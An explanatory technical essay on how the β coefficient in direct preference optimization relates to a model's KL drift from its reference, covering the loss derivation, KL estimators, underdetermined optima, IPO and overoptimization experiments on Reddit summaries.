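# How the Beta Coefficient in Direct Preference Optimization Controls Drift in Practice

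## What β means in DPO and how drift is measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO drops both stages and trains the language model directly on the judgments with an ordinary classification loss. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

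DPO has one main coefficient, β, which is usually said to control how far training may move the model from its starting point. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the open-source library TRL, says that "Higher β means less deviation from the reference model". Lambert goes further and writes that β explicitly sets the distance. Both statements rest on a correct derivation, but it describes the exact optimum, which a training run may not reach.

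### From a penalized objective to the DPO loss

DPO trains on preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In the original recipe, both responses come from a model that has already been trained on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses). DPO trains a second copy, π.

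Suppose for the moment that a reward function r(x, y) scores every possible response. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward of π's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that have little probability under the reference. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

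The derivation starts by solving this problem exactly. Put both terms under one average, divide by −β, and the task becomes minimizing the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a constant. A KL divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is that distribution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalizer that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every text the model could produce, which nobody can compute for a real language model.

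Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The third ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers y_w to y_l as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when y_w's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% when it is higher by 3.

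Now substitute the expression for the reward into the preference model. Only the difference of two rewards matters, and β · log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so the uncomputable normalizer cancels. What remains contains only policies. Put the trainable π in the place of π_opt, ask for the π that makes the recorded preferences most likely, and the result is the DPO loss for a pair:

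loss = −log σ(β · Δ)

Δ = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The margin Δ is the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses under π, minus the same difference under the reference. For a single response, β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. It equals the reward in the objective up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

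### What the optimum implies about β

The formula for the optimal policy divides the reward by β, so a smaller β amplifies reward differences and moves the policy further from the reference. This holds for any fixed reward function because the derivative of the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference with respect to 1/β is 1/β times the variance of the reward under that policy, and variance is never negative.

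An example with two responses shows the size of the effect. If the reference gives each response probability one half, and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the better response probability σ(1/β).

| β | Probability of the better response | Margin Δ | KL(π ‖ π_ref), nats | KL(π_ref ‖ π), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
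| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 10 | 0.69 | 4.31 |

The last column swaps the two policies. At β = 1 the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. Their difference is 1, as expected, and both are shifted by −0.62, which is the normalizer term that dropped out of the loss.

If the rewards are multiplied by ten, to 10 and 0, the optimal policy at β = 1 is the one in the bottom row, with a KL of 0.69 nats. If they are instead reduced to 0.1 and 0, β = 0.1 gives only 0.11 nats. The policy depends on the ratio of reward to β, so no value of β corresponds to a particular amount of drift, even in theory. The optimal policy drifts until a little more KL would add reward at a rate of exactly β per nat, and the KL at which that happens depends on the rewards. A limit would instead restrict the KL directly. The original DPO paper uses both kinds of setting. For its sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues ran the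 reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5.

DPO has no explicit rewards, so their scale has to come from the preferences. At the Bradley–Terry optimum, β · Δ equals the log-odds that labellers prefer one response to the other. If 73% prefer it, Δ is 1/β. If 99% do, Δ is about 4.6/β, or 46 nats at β = 0.1. At the same β, a dataset of clear-cut comparisons therefore requires more movement from the reference model than a dataset of close ones. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the log-odds are infinite, which is one reason the simple relation between β and KL can fail on finite data.

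Even for the exact solution, the KL distance depends on the reward scale as well as β, so Lambert's claim that β sets the distance is incomplete. He comes close to saying this when he notes that the best β depends on the model and the data.

### Where the KL went

RLHF with PPO penalizes drift as it happens, by sampling responses from the policy during training and subtracting β times each response's log-ratio from its reward. DPO doesn't sample responses during training. Its loss uses four log-probabilities per pair, those of y_w and y_l under π and the reference model, and both responses were in the dataset before training began. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model. The loss contains no sampled KL term, so it doesn't measure what π currently does with responses outside the pairs.

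The drift of a DPO run has to be measured separately. The usual method is to sample answers to a set of prompts from the trained policy, compute each answer's log-probability under that policy and the reference model, and average the differences. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain that this average is unbiased but noisy, and that a small sample can give a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative. Their alternative also samples answers, but it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adds these values up along the answer. This estimate cannot be negative, its variance is no higher than that of the plain average, and it adds little computation.

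A third estimator, popularized by John Schulman and often called K3, adds the term π_ref/π − 1 to each log-ratio. The extra term averages zero and keeps every sample non-negative. Amini and colleagues tested all three estimators on a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. With one sample per estimate, the plain average gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats, the token-by-token version 6.76 ± 0.11, and Schulman's estimator 6.28 ± 2.54. Schulman's estimator did worse because of rare samples, often negative reviews, that were likely under the reference but very unlikely under the trained policy, which made π_ref/π enormous. The estimator is unbiased in theory, and Amini and colleagues attribute its lower mean to numerical instability. A well-trained DPO model is close to the worst case for this estimator, since DPO is meant to suppress outputs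 the reference used to produce.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) adds that K3's gradient is biased even though its value is unbiased. This matters for reinforcement-learning methods that train on the estimate, but not for DPO, where the estimate is used only to measure drift.

The samples also have to come from the right model. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for one KL estimator, the estimator is unbiased only on tokens that the policy itself sampled. On other text, such as the responses in a preference dataset, it still gives a divergence of some sort but doesn't estimate KL in either direction. Yet most of what a DPO run reports about the policy's movement comes from those responses. The metrics that Hugging Face lists for TRL don't include KL, but they do include the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, the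 gap between them (β · Δ, which is divided by β to get the margin), and the share of pairs in the right order.

### Why two KL figures rarely compare

The KL in the RLHF objective averages over the trained policy's own responses and is called reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference's responses. The two are nearly equal for small movements, as the first row of the table shows, but at β = 0.1 reverse KL is 0.69 nats and forward KL is 4.31. Reverse KL cannot exceed log 2 in that example, because that is its value when all the probability moves onto a response that already had half of it. Forward KL grows without bound as the policy's probability for a response the reference still produces approaches zero.

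Forward KL can sometimes be estimated from a run's ordinary logs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that if the reference model was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, those responses resemble samples from it. The average log-ratio on preferred responses, which the logs give after division by β, is then roughly minus the forward KL. This also explains why the probability of the preferred responses falls during a DPO run, since a policy that moves away from the reference will usually lose probability on the reference's typical output. The approximation is only as good as the resemblance, and I would not expect it to be very accurate for datasets like those behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, where, as Lambert reports, the preferred responses came from a different model, Qwen 3 32B.

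Response length causes as much confusion as direction. Per-response KL sums the log-ratios of all the tokens, and per-token KL divides that sum by the number of tokens. Ten nats per response is 0.1 nats per token for a 100-token summary and 0.02 for a 500-token answer. Rafailov and colleagues reported the per-response sum in 2023. DPO is known to lengthen answers, which can raise per-response KL even when per-token KL stays the same.

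Studies also differ in their prompts, sampling temperature, cap on response length and reference model. So a KL of 6 in one paper and 12 in another may not mean that the second model drifted further. Comparisons are much more reliable within a single set-up that uses one estimator and one reference model.

Even when measured perfectly, KL is a poor way to compare training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of only about 6 nats, and reinforcement learning reached a similar effect at a much higher KL. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to reward can still increase KL, and a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

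### Gold quality and overoptimization

Drift matters because it can affect quality. Gold quality is the quality we actually want, as opposed to the score that training improves. To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against the proxies. As optimization continued, the larger model's gold score rose and then fell, which they call overoptimization.

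They also varied the KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning runs. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It changed where a run ended on the curve of gold score against KL without changing the curve itself. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

In DPO, overoptimization means that the loss can keep improving while gold quality falls, even though there is no separate proxy model to exploit. The 2023 DPO paper left open whether this happens and whether a slight late drop in one of its own curves was an example. A year later, Rafailov and colleagues found that gold quality in DPO does rise and then fall.

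Studies on real text have no gold reward model, so most of them use a win rate. A judge, usually a stronger language model, compares the trained model's response to each prompt with a fixed alternative, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. The original DPO paper compared GPT-4's judgments with those of people on Reddit summaries. Human raters preferred DPO summaries to PPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under a prompt that also asked about conciseness. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 70% and 67% of individual comparisons, respectively, while the humans agreed with each other on 65%. GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more human rater. But changing its prompt moved the win rate by seven points, enough to change which method it preferred, so a three-point difference between two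 values of β could depend on the judge's prompt.

### The usual values

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the Reddit summaries, where DPO won about 61% of comparisons with the human-written reference summaries. They said they had not meaningfully tuned β. An early edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* also had 0.1 as the default, and the August 2026 documentation still does, along with a default of three epochs, or passes through the preference data. EasyDeL, another training library, also defaults to β = 0.1.

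The libraries' documentation is less consistent about what β does. According to EasyDeL's documentation, higher values make training "focus more on preference matching", which sounds like the opposite of staying near the reference. TRL's page describes β in one place as the strength of the preference signal and in another as a restraint on deviation. Each description has some basis, since β also multiplies the gradient of the loss.

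## A three-response problem in which β leaves the drift undetermined

In the exact solution, β and the rewards together determine the drift. That requires every response to have a reward, but preference data only give information about the responses that labellers compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Labellers have compared A with B twice, with each response winning once, and have never compared C with either.

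The reference gives A and B the same probability, so the margin Δ is log[π(A)/π(B)]. The total loss for the two comparisons, −log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ), is lowest at Δ = 0, so any policy that makes A and B equally likely minimizes it, whatever β is. C's probability, t, doesn't appear in the loss. If t is one third, the policy equals the reference and the KL is zero. If t is 0, A and B have probability one half each and the KL is 0.41 nats. As t approaches 1, the KL approaches ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum possible for three responses and a uniform reference.

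Now let A win three comparisons out of four. The loss is lowest when β · Δ equals the log-odds of A winning, so the optimal margin is ln 3 / β. This fixes the ratio of A to B, but t is still free. The KL is ln 3 minus the entropy of the policy:

| β | Ratio of A to B | KL at t = 0 | KL at t = 1/3 | KL at t = 0.98 | Smallest possible KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
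| 0.5 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

β does have some effect here. Pulling A and B further apart takes some movement, so the smallest possible KL rises as β falls. But the upper limit is ln 3 in every row. A policy at β = 1 can be 0.99 nats from the reference while another at β = 0.1 is only 0.46 nats away, and both minimize their loss exactly.

These results are consistent with the derivation of DPO. Each policy is the exact RLHF optimum for some reward function that fits the labels, and these reward functions differ in the reward they assign to C. At β = 1 and t = 0.98, the implicit rewards are −3.1 for A, −4.2 for B and 1.1 for C, so C has a much higher reward than A although nobody has judged C. RLHF also needs a reward for C, and its reward model may be inaccurate. But that reward is fixed before policy training begins, so each β has one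 optimal policy and one KL.

The usual training logs would give a partial warning. The margin and the share of correctly ordered pairs are the same for every t, but A's implicit reward at β = 1 is 0.41 when t is one third and −3.1 when t is 0.98. If both compared responses become less probable, some other response must have become more probable. In this problem it can only be C, but with a language model the logs don't show which responses gained.

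### The general argument

Rafailov and colleagues gave a general version of this argument in 2024. Each comparison is a row of numbers with one column for every possible combination of prompt and response, with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 everywhere else. The rows form a matrix Q, and the policy is written as a column of log-ratios, log π − log π_ref. Multiplying Q by this column gives the margins, and the loss depends only on the margins. A change to the log-ratios therefore doesn't affect the loss if it is in the null space of Q, meaning that Q multiplied by the change is zero. For A and B the rows are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Their null space contains every change that moves A and B by the same amount, and every change to C alone.

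A real dataset has vastly fewer comparisons than there are possible responses, so its null space is enormous. The probabilities still have to add up to one, however, and for that reason the proposition has two conditions:

- Some non-zero change that affects only responses in the dataset lies in the null space.
- Every prompt has at least one response that is missing from the dataset.

When both hold, we can start from any minimum of the loss, use the null-space change to lower the probability of some response in the data, and give the freed probability to the missing responses. This leaves the loss unchanged, so infinitely many minima put weight on out-of-distribution responses.

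The second condition is trivial for language, and pairwise data always meet the first. Every row has one +1 and one −1 for the same prompt, so lowering the log-probabilities of all the prompt's recorded responses by the same amount changes no margin. Rafailov and colleagues call the first condition harder and offer conflicting labels as a way to meet it. Their example is the three-response problem with one win each, where they list (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) among the minima (strictly, the latter is a limit, since the ratio of two zero probabilities is undefined). The conflicting labels instead give the loss a minimum at a finite margin. Without them, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

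To see where probability goes during training, Rafailov and colleagues built a small tree that imitates text generation. The policy makes three successive choices, each from three actions, which gives 27 possible sequences, few enough to track individually. They used a recurrent neural network as the policy, fine-tuned it on three demonstration sequences, and then trained it on a single preference between two of them. They ran DPO and two related methods at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

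A large share of the probability ended up on a few sequences outside the preference pair, with similar trends across a fifty-fold range of β. The DPO runs were very noisy, though. One run at β = 0.1 seemed to keep a good deal of probability on the preferred sequence, and three repeats at the same β were also noisy. This is roughly what one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where the probability should go. The results are limited evidence about β, because Rafailov and colleagues plotted sequence probabilities rather than KL, and because a single preference has no finite optimal margin. The tree therefore combines missing comparisons with the lack of a finite optimal margin, which can occur even when labellers have compared every response.

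### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) described this other problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If A beats B every time, the log-odds are infinite, and dividing them by β still gives an infinite margin. The optimal policy therefore gives B zero probability whether β is 0.01 or 100.

This can happen even when labellers as a whole disagree. If 80% of them would prefer A, three independent comparisons will still all favour A about half the time, and a single comparison is always unanimous. Since preference datasets commonly have one label per pair, most of their pairs enter the loss as if the preference were certain.

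In the three-response problem, an infinite margin between A and B drives B's probability to zero, so A and C split all of the probability. The reverse KL is then between 0.41 and 1.10 nats, again depending on t. The forward KL is infinite because the reference produces B a third of the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested a case with no missing comparisons. They compared each pair of three responses once and chose results that formed a consistent ranking. Each response had an adjustable score (a logit), which a softmax turned into a probability. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top response at every β they tried, and ten random seeds gave nearly identical curves.

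They suggest that RLHF avoids this in practice because its reward model underfits. An ideal reward model would assign infinite rewards to unanimous data, but a regularized one assigns finite rewards, so the KL penalty can still counteract them. DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO). Its objective is the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from the policy that produced the data, minus β times the KL. DPO's objective in effect replaces that probability, which is at most 1, with the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives IPO's optimum, in which each reference probability is multiplied by exp(w/β) and normalized, where w is the response's average probability of winning. Because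 w lies between 0 and 1, no margin at this optimum can exceed 1/β.

For a dataset of pairs, the IPO loss is a squared error:

loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

The target margin is 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1, even when the labels are unanimous, and the loss rises if the policy exceeds it. With two responses, a uniform reference and A always winning, A gets a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. When A wins 75% of comparisons, the opposing targets average to a margin of 1/(4β).

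IPO gives every pair a finite margin, but it doesn't determine t. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take a uniform reference over three responses and data that cover only two, and find that every policy with the right ratio between those two is a global minimum. Their theorem that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data-generating policy and the reference can produce exactly the same responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise assumes that both give every response a positive probability before stating an explicit optimum. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO keep the ratio within a pair near the reference's ratio, but don't do the same for the probability of each response. IPO did drift less than DPO at the same β when Rafailov and colleagues measured both on Reddit summaries,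 so bounding the margins seems to help even though it leaves t undetermined.

### What the data would have to cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives two coverage conditions for how much the data must contain to control drift, both for data sampled from the reference policy. Global coverage requires a constant C such that no policy gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The paper proves that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF.

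Their proof that local coverage isn't enough for DPO also uses three responses, but the reference never produces the third. If the DPO policy's implicit rewards for the other two are each too low by a small amount e, the policy gives each of them exp(−e/β) times its optimal probability, and the leftover probability has to go to the third response. The reference gives that response zero probability, so the KL is infinite.

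The leak grows as β shrinks. For an error of 0.01, it is about 1% of the probability at β = 1 and 9.5% at β = 0.1. A language model's softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the KL in a real run is finite, but it can be large. If that 9.5% went to one long text with a reference probability of e^(−200), it would contribute about 19 nats. Because its probabilities are never zero, a language model also technically satisfies global coverage, but C would have to be at least e^200. The guaranteed bound on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to C, so it would be useless.

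RLHF does better here because its reward model has bounded outputs. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the KL of the optimal policy is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is 20 nats. That is loose, but DPO has no such limit because its implicit rewards can be arbitrarily large. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail on the same example if its reward model could give the third response an infinite reward, but they consider that unrealistic because implementations usually clip or normalize rewards. They also warn that KL can be bounded even when probability ratios on rare responses are enormous, which is partly why some methods replace KL with a χ² penalty.

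Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state two conditions of their own in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. One is that the comparisons for each prompt form a connected graph, with responses as points and comparisons as links. They need this to derive a correct policy from correct margins, and they say that datasets with reasonable coverage meet it naturally. That may be true of the responses in the dataset, but the graph would have to include every response the model could produce, because comparing only A and B gives a connected graph and still leaves C's probability undetermined.

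Yang and colleagues' main theorem concerns the reference policy. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the preferred one, but 75% of labellers choose the preferred one. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum improves the ratio by a factor of three, which still leaves the rejected response nearly seven times as likely. The preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one only if β is below about 0.37. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives whenever the RLHF optimum still makes the rejected response more likely.

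I think this claims too much. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimum whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimum, and their proof doesn't depend on which response ends up ahead. The condition is useful for identifying when β is too large for the optimum to reverse the reference's ranking, but RLHF and DPO would both keep the wrong order then. The paper's further claim that DPO's gradient fades before the order flips depends on the size of β times the reference's log-ratio. In this example at β = 0.1, the gradient's weight only falls from 0.50 to 0.43 by the time the two responses are level.

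### Which minimum training reaches

These arguments all concern the set of policies that minimize the loss. A training run starts from the reference policy and takes a finite number of steps, so it may be unable to reach most of that set.

Take A, B and C again, with A winning three comparisons in four, and give each response its own logit. Gradient descent from the reference raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. The policy ends at a KL of 0.09 nats for β = 1, 0.31 for β = 0.5 and 1.07 for β = 0.1. The policy with 98% of its probability on C is also a minimum, but gradient descent from the reference never reaches it. If A and B win one comparison each, the policy stays at the reference. So in this simple model, the starting point determines the drift that the loss leaves undetermined, and drift rises as β falls, as the usual description of β suggests.

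A language model uses the same parameters to produce the logits of all responses, so training on A and B will also change the probability of C. Song and colleagues give an example in which each response has two features: (1, 0) for A, (½, ½) for B and (0, 1) for C. The policy learns one weight per feature, and the step from A to B is the same as the step from B to C, so the probability ratio of A to B that the policy learns from the data is also the ratio of B to C. If A is preferred to B in three of four comparisons and β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C must be in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, and the KL is 0.31 nats. The KL rises to 0.72 nats at β = 0.5 and 1.10 nats at β = 0.1.

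With shared parameters, the loss has exactly one minimum for each β, and so one KL. But the KL at β = 1 is more than three times what it was with separate logits on the same data. Sharing parameters can therefore determine the drift, and the amount of drift depends on the model.

They can also move probability to a response that nobody compared, and this may be a good thing. If B had won three in four instead, the ratio would be 1 : 3 : 9. C would get 69% of the probability, and A and B would both fall below their original third. That is an improvement if C really is the best response. Song and colleagues use this mechanism to explain how DPO can improve a model while it lowers the probability of both responses in its pairs. (The rewards printed in their example make C the worst response, so the two entries of the reward vector appear to be swapped.)

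They also simulated it, with 100 responses described by 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. DPO raised the probability of the best response even though it was not among those 50. In a second simulation with 500 unrelated responses and data on half of them, the average probability of the other half also rose, but nothing ensured that the gains went to good responses. This is a little puzzling, since plain gradient descent on separate logits from a uniform reference can only lower the total probability of responses outside the data. Presumably the optimizer or their policy setup made the difference.

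Early stopping also keeps the margins finite, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge. If training stops when the loss on a unanimous pair reaches 0.05, then β · Δ is about 3 and the margin is about 3/β, so it depends on β again. A run that stops after a fixed number of steps also has a finite margin, but that margin depends on the learning rate and how quickly the model fits the pair, as well as on β.

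How much slack remains in a real model is an empirical question. The recurrent network in the tree experiment shared its parameters and started from the reference, and it still moved a lot of probability outside the pair. Song and colleagues have some evidence from language models. They added a penalty on the KL, measured on fresh samples from the policy, to the DPO loss, and called the result HyPO. They compared it with DPO after one epoch on Reddit summaries of at most 53 tokens, averaging over three seeds:

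| Model | Method | KL from reference, nats | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

An explicit penalty on KL should reduce KL, but the win rate also rose by four to six points, so at least some of the movement under DPO alone was probably not improving the summaries.

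## Seven values of β on Reddit summaries

Only measurements can show how much of this freedom a real training run uses. Rafailov and colleagues took them in the 2024 paper that contains the null-space argument. They trained Pythia models, a family of open research models, at seven values of β, then measured how far each model had drifted and how good its summaries were. The models are small, but later papers still cite the experiment as evidence that DPO overoptimizes.

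### The runs

The training data were about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, known as the TL;DR dataset. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on TL;DR summaries to get a reference policy, then trained copies of it for one epoch with three different losses. Besides DPO and IPO, they used SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which applies a hinge loss to the margin. Writing m for β · Δ, the three losses are:

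| Method | Loss for one pair | When m exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | The loss keeps falling |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | The loss stays at zero |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | The loss rises again |

In this form, IPO has a target margin of 1/β, twice the target in the original IPO paper. Seven values of β, three losses and three model sizes make 63 runs.

Every run used the RMSProp optimizer with 128 pairs per step, so one epoch was about 719 steps. The learning rate rose to its full value of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps.

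Rafailov and colleagues evaluated each model by having it summarize 256 held-out posts at temperature 1. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the human-written one from the dataset, with the two in random order to cancel any position bias. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. The win rates for two neighbouring values of β could easily differ by that much by chance, so the pattern across many runs is better evidence than the ranking of any two settings.

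Rafailov and colleagues call the seven values "KL budgets", with a smaller β meaning a larger budget. The term is slightly misleading because no run had a cap on its KL.

### How far the models moved

The KL at the end of the epoch clearly depended on β with all three losses. This is what the usual description of β suggests, even though the loss may leave drift undetermined in principle.

β probably didn't have this effect by acting as a learning rate. The gradient of the DPO loss for a pair is, up to sign, β · σ(−βΔ) times the gradient of the margin Δ. RMSProp divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which largely cancels the constant factor β that would otherwise slow training when β is small. The factor σ(−βΔ) is different because it shrinks as the model learns a pair. At a margin of 10 nats, it is 0.48 for β = 0.01, 0.27 for β = 0.1 and 0.007 for β = 0.5. A run with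 β = 0.5 therefore gives such a pair almost no weight, while a run with β = 0.01 still gives it nearly as much as at the start.

KL also rose almost monotonically during the epoch at every β, whereas it would have been flat if the policy had settled at an optimum. The final KL therefore depends on the number of training steps as well as on β. Rafailov and colleagues used only one learning rate, and a different one might have produced a different final KL at every β.

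Drift also varied with model size. The 1B model reached much higher KLs than the larger models at the same β, so a value tuned on a small model may allow a different amount of drift on a large one. But smaller models may not always drift further. In Song and colleagues' DPO runs on Reddit summaries, the 2.8B Pythia model drifted further than the 1.4B one.

IPO generally reached lower KLs than the other two losses at the same β, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO had the best-controlled KL. This supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO doesn't enforce its KL constraint effectively. But what counts as "the same β" is partly a matter of convention. If we halve the IPO target to 1/(2β), as in the original version, the loss at β = 0.1 has the target it previously had at β = 0.2. IPO also did better when the losses were compared at equal KL, which avoids this problem.

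The SLiC results suggest why IPO might drift less. SLiC also gives the model no incentive to increase a margin beyond 1/β, yet it performed similarly to DPO. Unlike SLiC, IPO also penalizes margins that exceed their target. This penalty may matter more than the lack of incentive, because all pairs share the model's parameters and training on one pair can push another's margin past its target. The experiment didn't isolate this effect.

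### How win rate changed with KL

With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The decline came almost immediately for the 1B model. The 6.9B model was less prone to this overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO. Both larger models produced much better summaries than the 1B model.

Single runs with small β showed a similar rise and fall. They did best after about 25% of the data, then got worse while their KL continued to grow. A quarter of the epoch is about step 180, only 30 steps after the warm-up ended. If the learning rate stayed constant after the warm-up, about five-sixths of the total training (the learning rate summed over all steps) took place after the best checkpoint.

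The 25% figure is approximate because each run had only four intermediate checkpoints, so the true peak could have come noticeably earlier or later. The paper's wording is also inconsistent. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the early peak to wider KL budgets in the main text, but their caption for the two smaller models says that the decline is strongest "under a low KL budget", which taken literally would mean a large β. The main text is more plausible, since a run with a small β should reach a damaging KL sooner.

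Rafailov and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of paired assistant replies in which annotators judged which was more helpful or, in a separate part, less harmful. DPO and SLiC again overoptimized. The hump is therefore less likely to be specific to Pythia or Reddit summaries, but Gemma 2 2B is also small and GPT-4 was again the judge. Rafailov and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger models. Since the 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization than the 1B model, a much larger model might not decline as early or as steeply.

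Later papers haven't always described the result the same way. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves of performance against KL as common among methods of this kind. *AlphaDPO* (2024) also refers to a hump, but calls it "diminishing returns" from a larger KL budget. Diminishing returns would mean that more drift still helps a little, whereas in Rafailov and colleagues' runs more drift made the summaries worse.

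### The fitted curve

To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning against a reward model. Its constants are usually called α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the coefficient in DPO, so here they are a and b:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gold reward and d is the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. The formula gives R = 0 at d = 0, where the policy is still the reference. The reference already wins some comparisons, so R makes most sense as the gain in win rate over the reference.

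To find the peak, differentiate:

R′(d) = a − b · log d − b

The derivative is zero when log d = a/b − 1, or d = exp(a/b − 1). This point is a maximum if b is positive, because the second derivative, −b/d, is then negative. The KL there is exp(2a/b − 2), and substituting d back into the formula gives a maximum gain of b · d.

For illustration, suppose a = 12 and b = 5, with R in percentage points. R then peaks at d = exp(1.4), or about 4.06.

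| KL, nats | d | Gain in win rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 17.1 |
| 16.4 | 4.06 | 20.3 |
| 36 | 6 | 18.2 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 121.5 | 11.02 | 0 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Between 4 and 42 nats, the gain is within about 3 points of its maximum, and 3 points is roughly the standard error of a win rate from 256 prompts. An experiment of this size could therefore detect the hump without locating its peak precisely. The peak's location is also sensitive to the constants. Increasing a by 10% moves it from 16.4 to 26.6 nats. But because the top is flat, a moderate error in choosing β may reduce the gain only slightly.

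The formula also implies that the gain falls to zero when d reaches exp(a/b), which is e times the value of d at the peak. For any positive a and b, the KL at that point is e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak. Extrapolating much further would be unwise, because the formula keeps falling without limit and a win rate cannot go below zero.

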